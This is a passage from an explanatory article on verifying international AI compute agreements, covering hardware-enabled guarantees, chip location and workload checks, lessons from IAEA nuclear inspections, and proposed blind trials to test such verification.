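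Some designs would also enforce rules. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, is a proposed device that would block forbidden computations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that it could first be used to help buyers prove they were complying with their export licences. The United States could require this even if China did not trust the devices, but a treaty would need devices that both governments had examined.

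Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that people could probably get around the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an assessment that such chip features may take several years to develop and deploy. Governments could therefore start checking locations and customers soon, but reliable checks on workloads still need more research.

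### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The IAEA checks whether a country's nuclear material matches its declared stock. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. An AI agency could set similar goals. For instance, if 758 missing H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 39 days, the agency would have to check sites with that many chips about once a month.

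Advanced chips suit this kind of accounting in some ways. A few factories make nearly all of them, so a register could begin there, and the largest training runs need enormous sites. But the IAEA's history shows the danger of visiting only declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the agency inspected its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

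Computing workloads are much harder to check than uranium. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment ended, but forbidden computing leaves no such physical trace. An operator can also switch a cluster from permitted to forbidden work in minutes by changing the software. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a limit on operations that is strict today may be too loose in two years.

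Secrets are also harder to protect during inspections of data centres than of enrichment plants. Plant operators can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors measure the uranium, but data centre inspectors would have to check the model and its training code, which are themselves secret.

Because chips become obsolete quickly, any monitoring device has to work with new hardware every year or two, whereas an inspector can use the same method on plutonium for decades. But obsolescence also means that a hidden stock of H100s matters less each year, while hidden plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. If a treaty required monitoring features in all new chips, the older, unmonitored ones would gradually become less important.

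### Tests that could change minds

A blind trial would be the best test of location checks. An independent body could choose 1,000 chips in several countries, move some of them without telling the people running the checks, and publish how many moves the checks missed and how many false alarms they produced. A system that checked 100,000 chips a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 100 false alarms a day, too many for BIS to investigate. A low error rate would resolve much of the industry's objection. If many moved chips went unnoticed, supporters of the Chip Security Act would have to rely more on inspections.

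Nvidia's new requirement could provide larger-scale evidence if the company or BIS published how many chips reported a location and how many of those chips were there when inspectors checked.

A test of workload checks would need both American and Chinese engineers, because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other has examined. They could build a small cluster together, where one team would run a mixture of declared and undeclared jobs and the other would try to find the undeclared ones without seeing any secret code. The results would give negotiators a measured chance of discovery to use in the earlier formula for cheating, though they would not show whether either country could find a hidden data centre.
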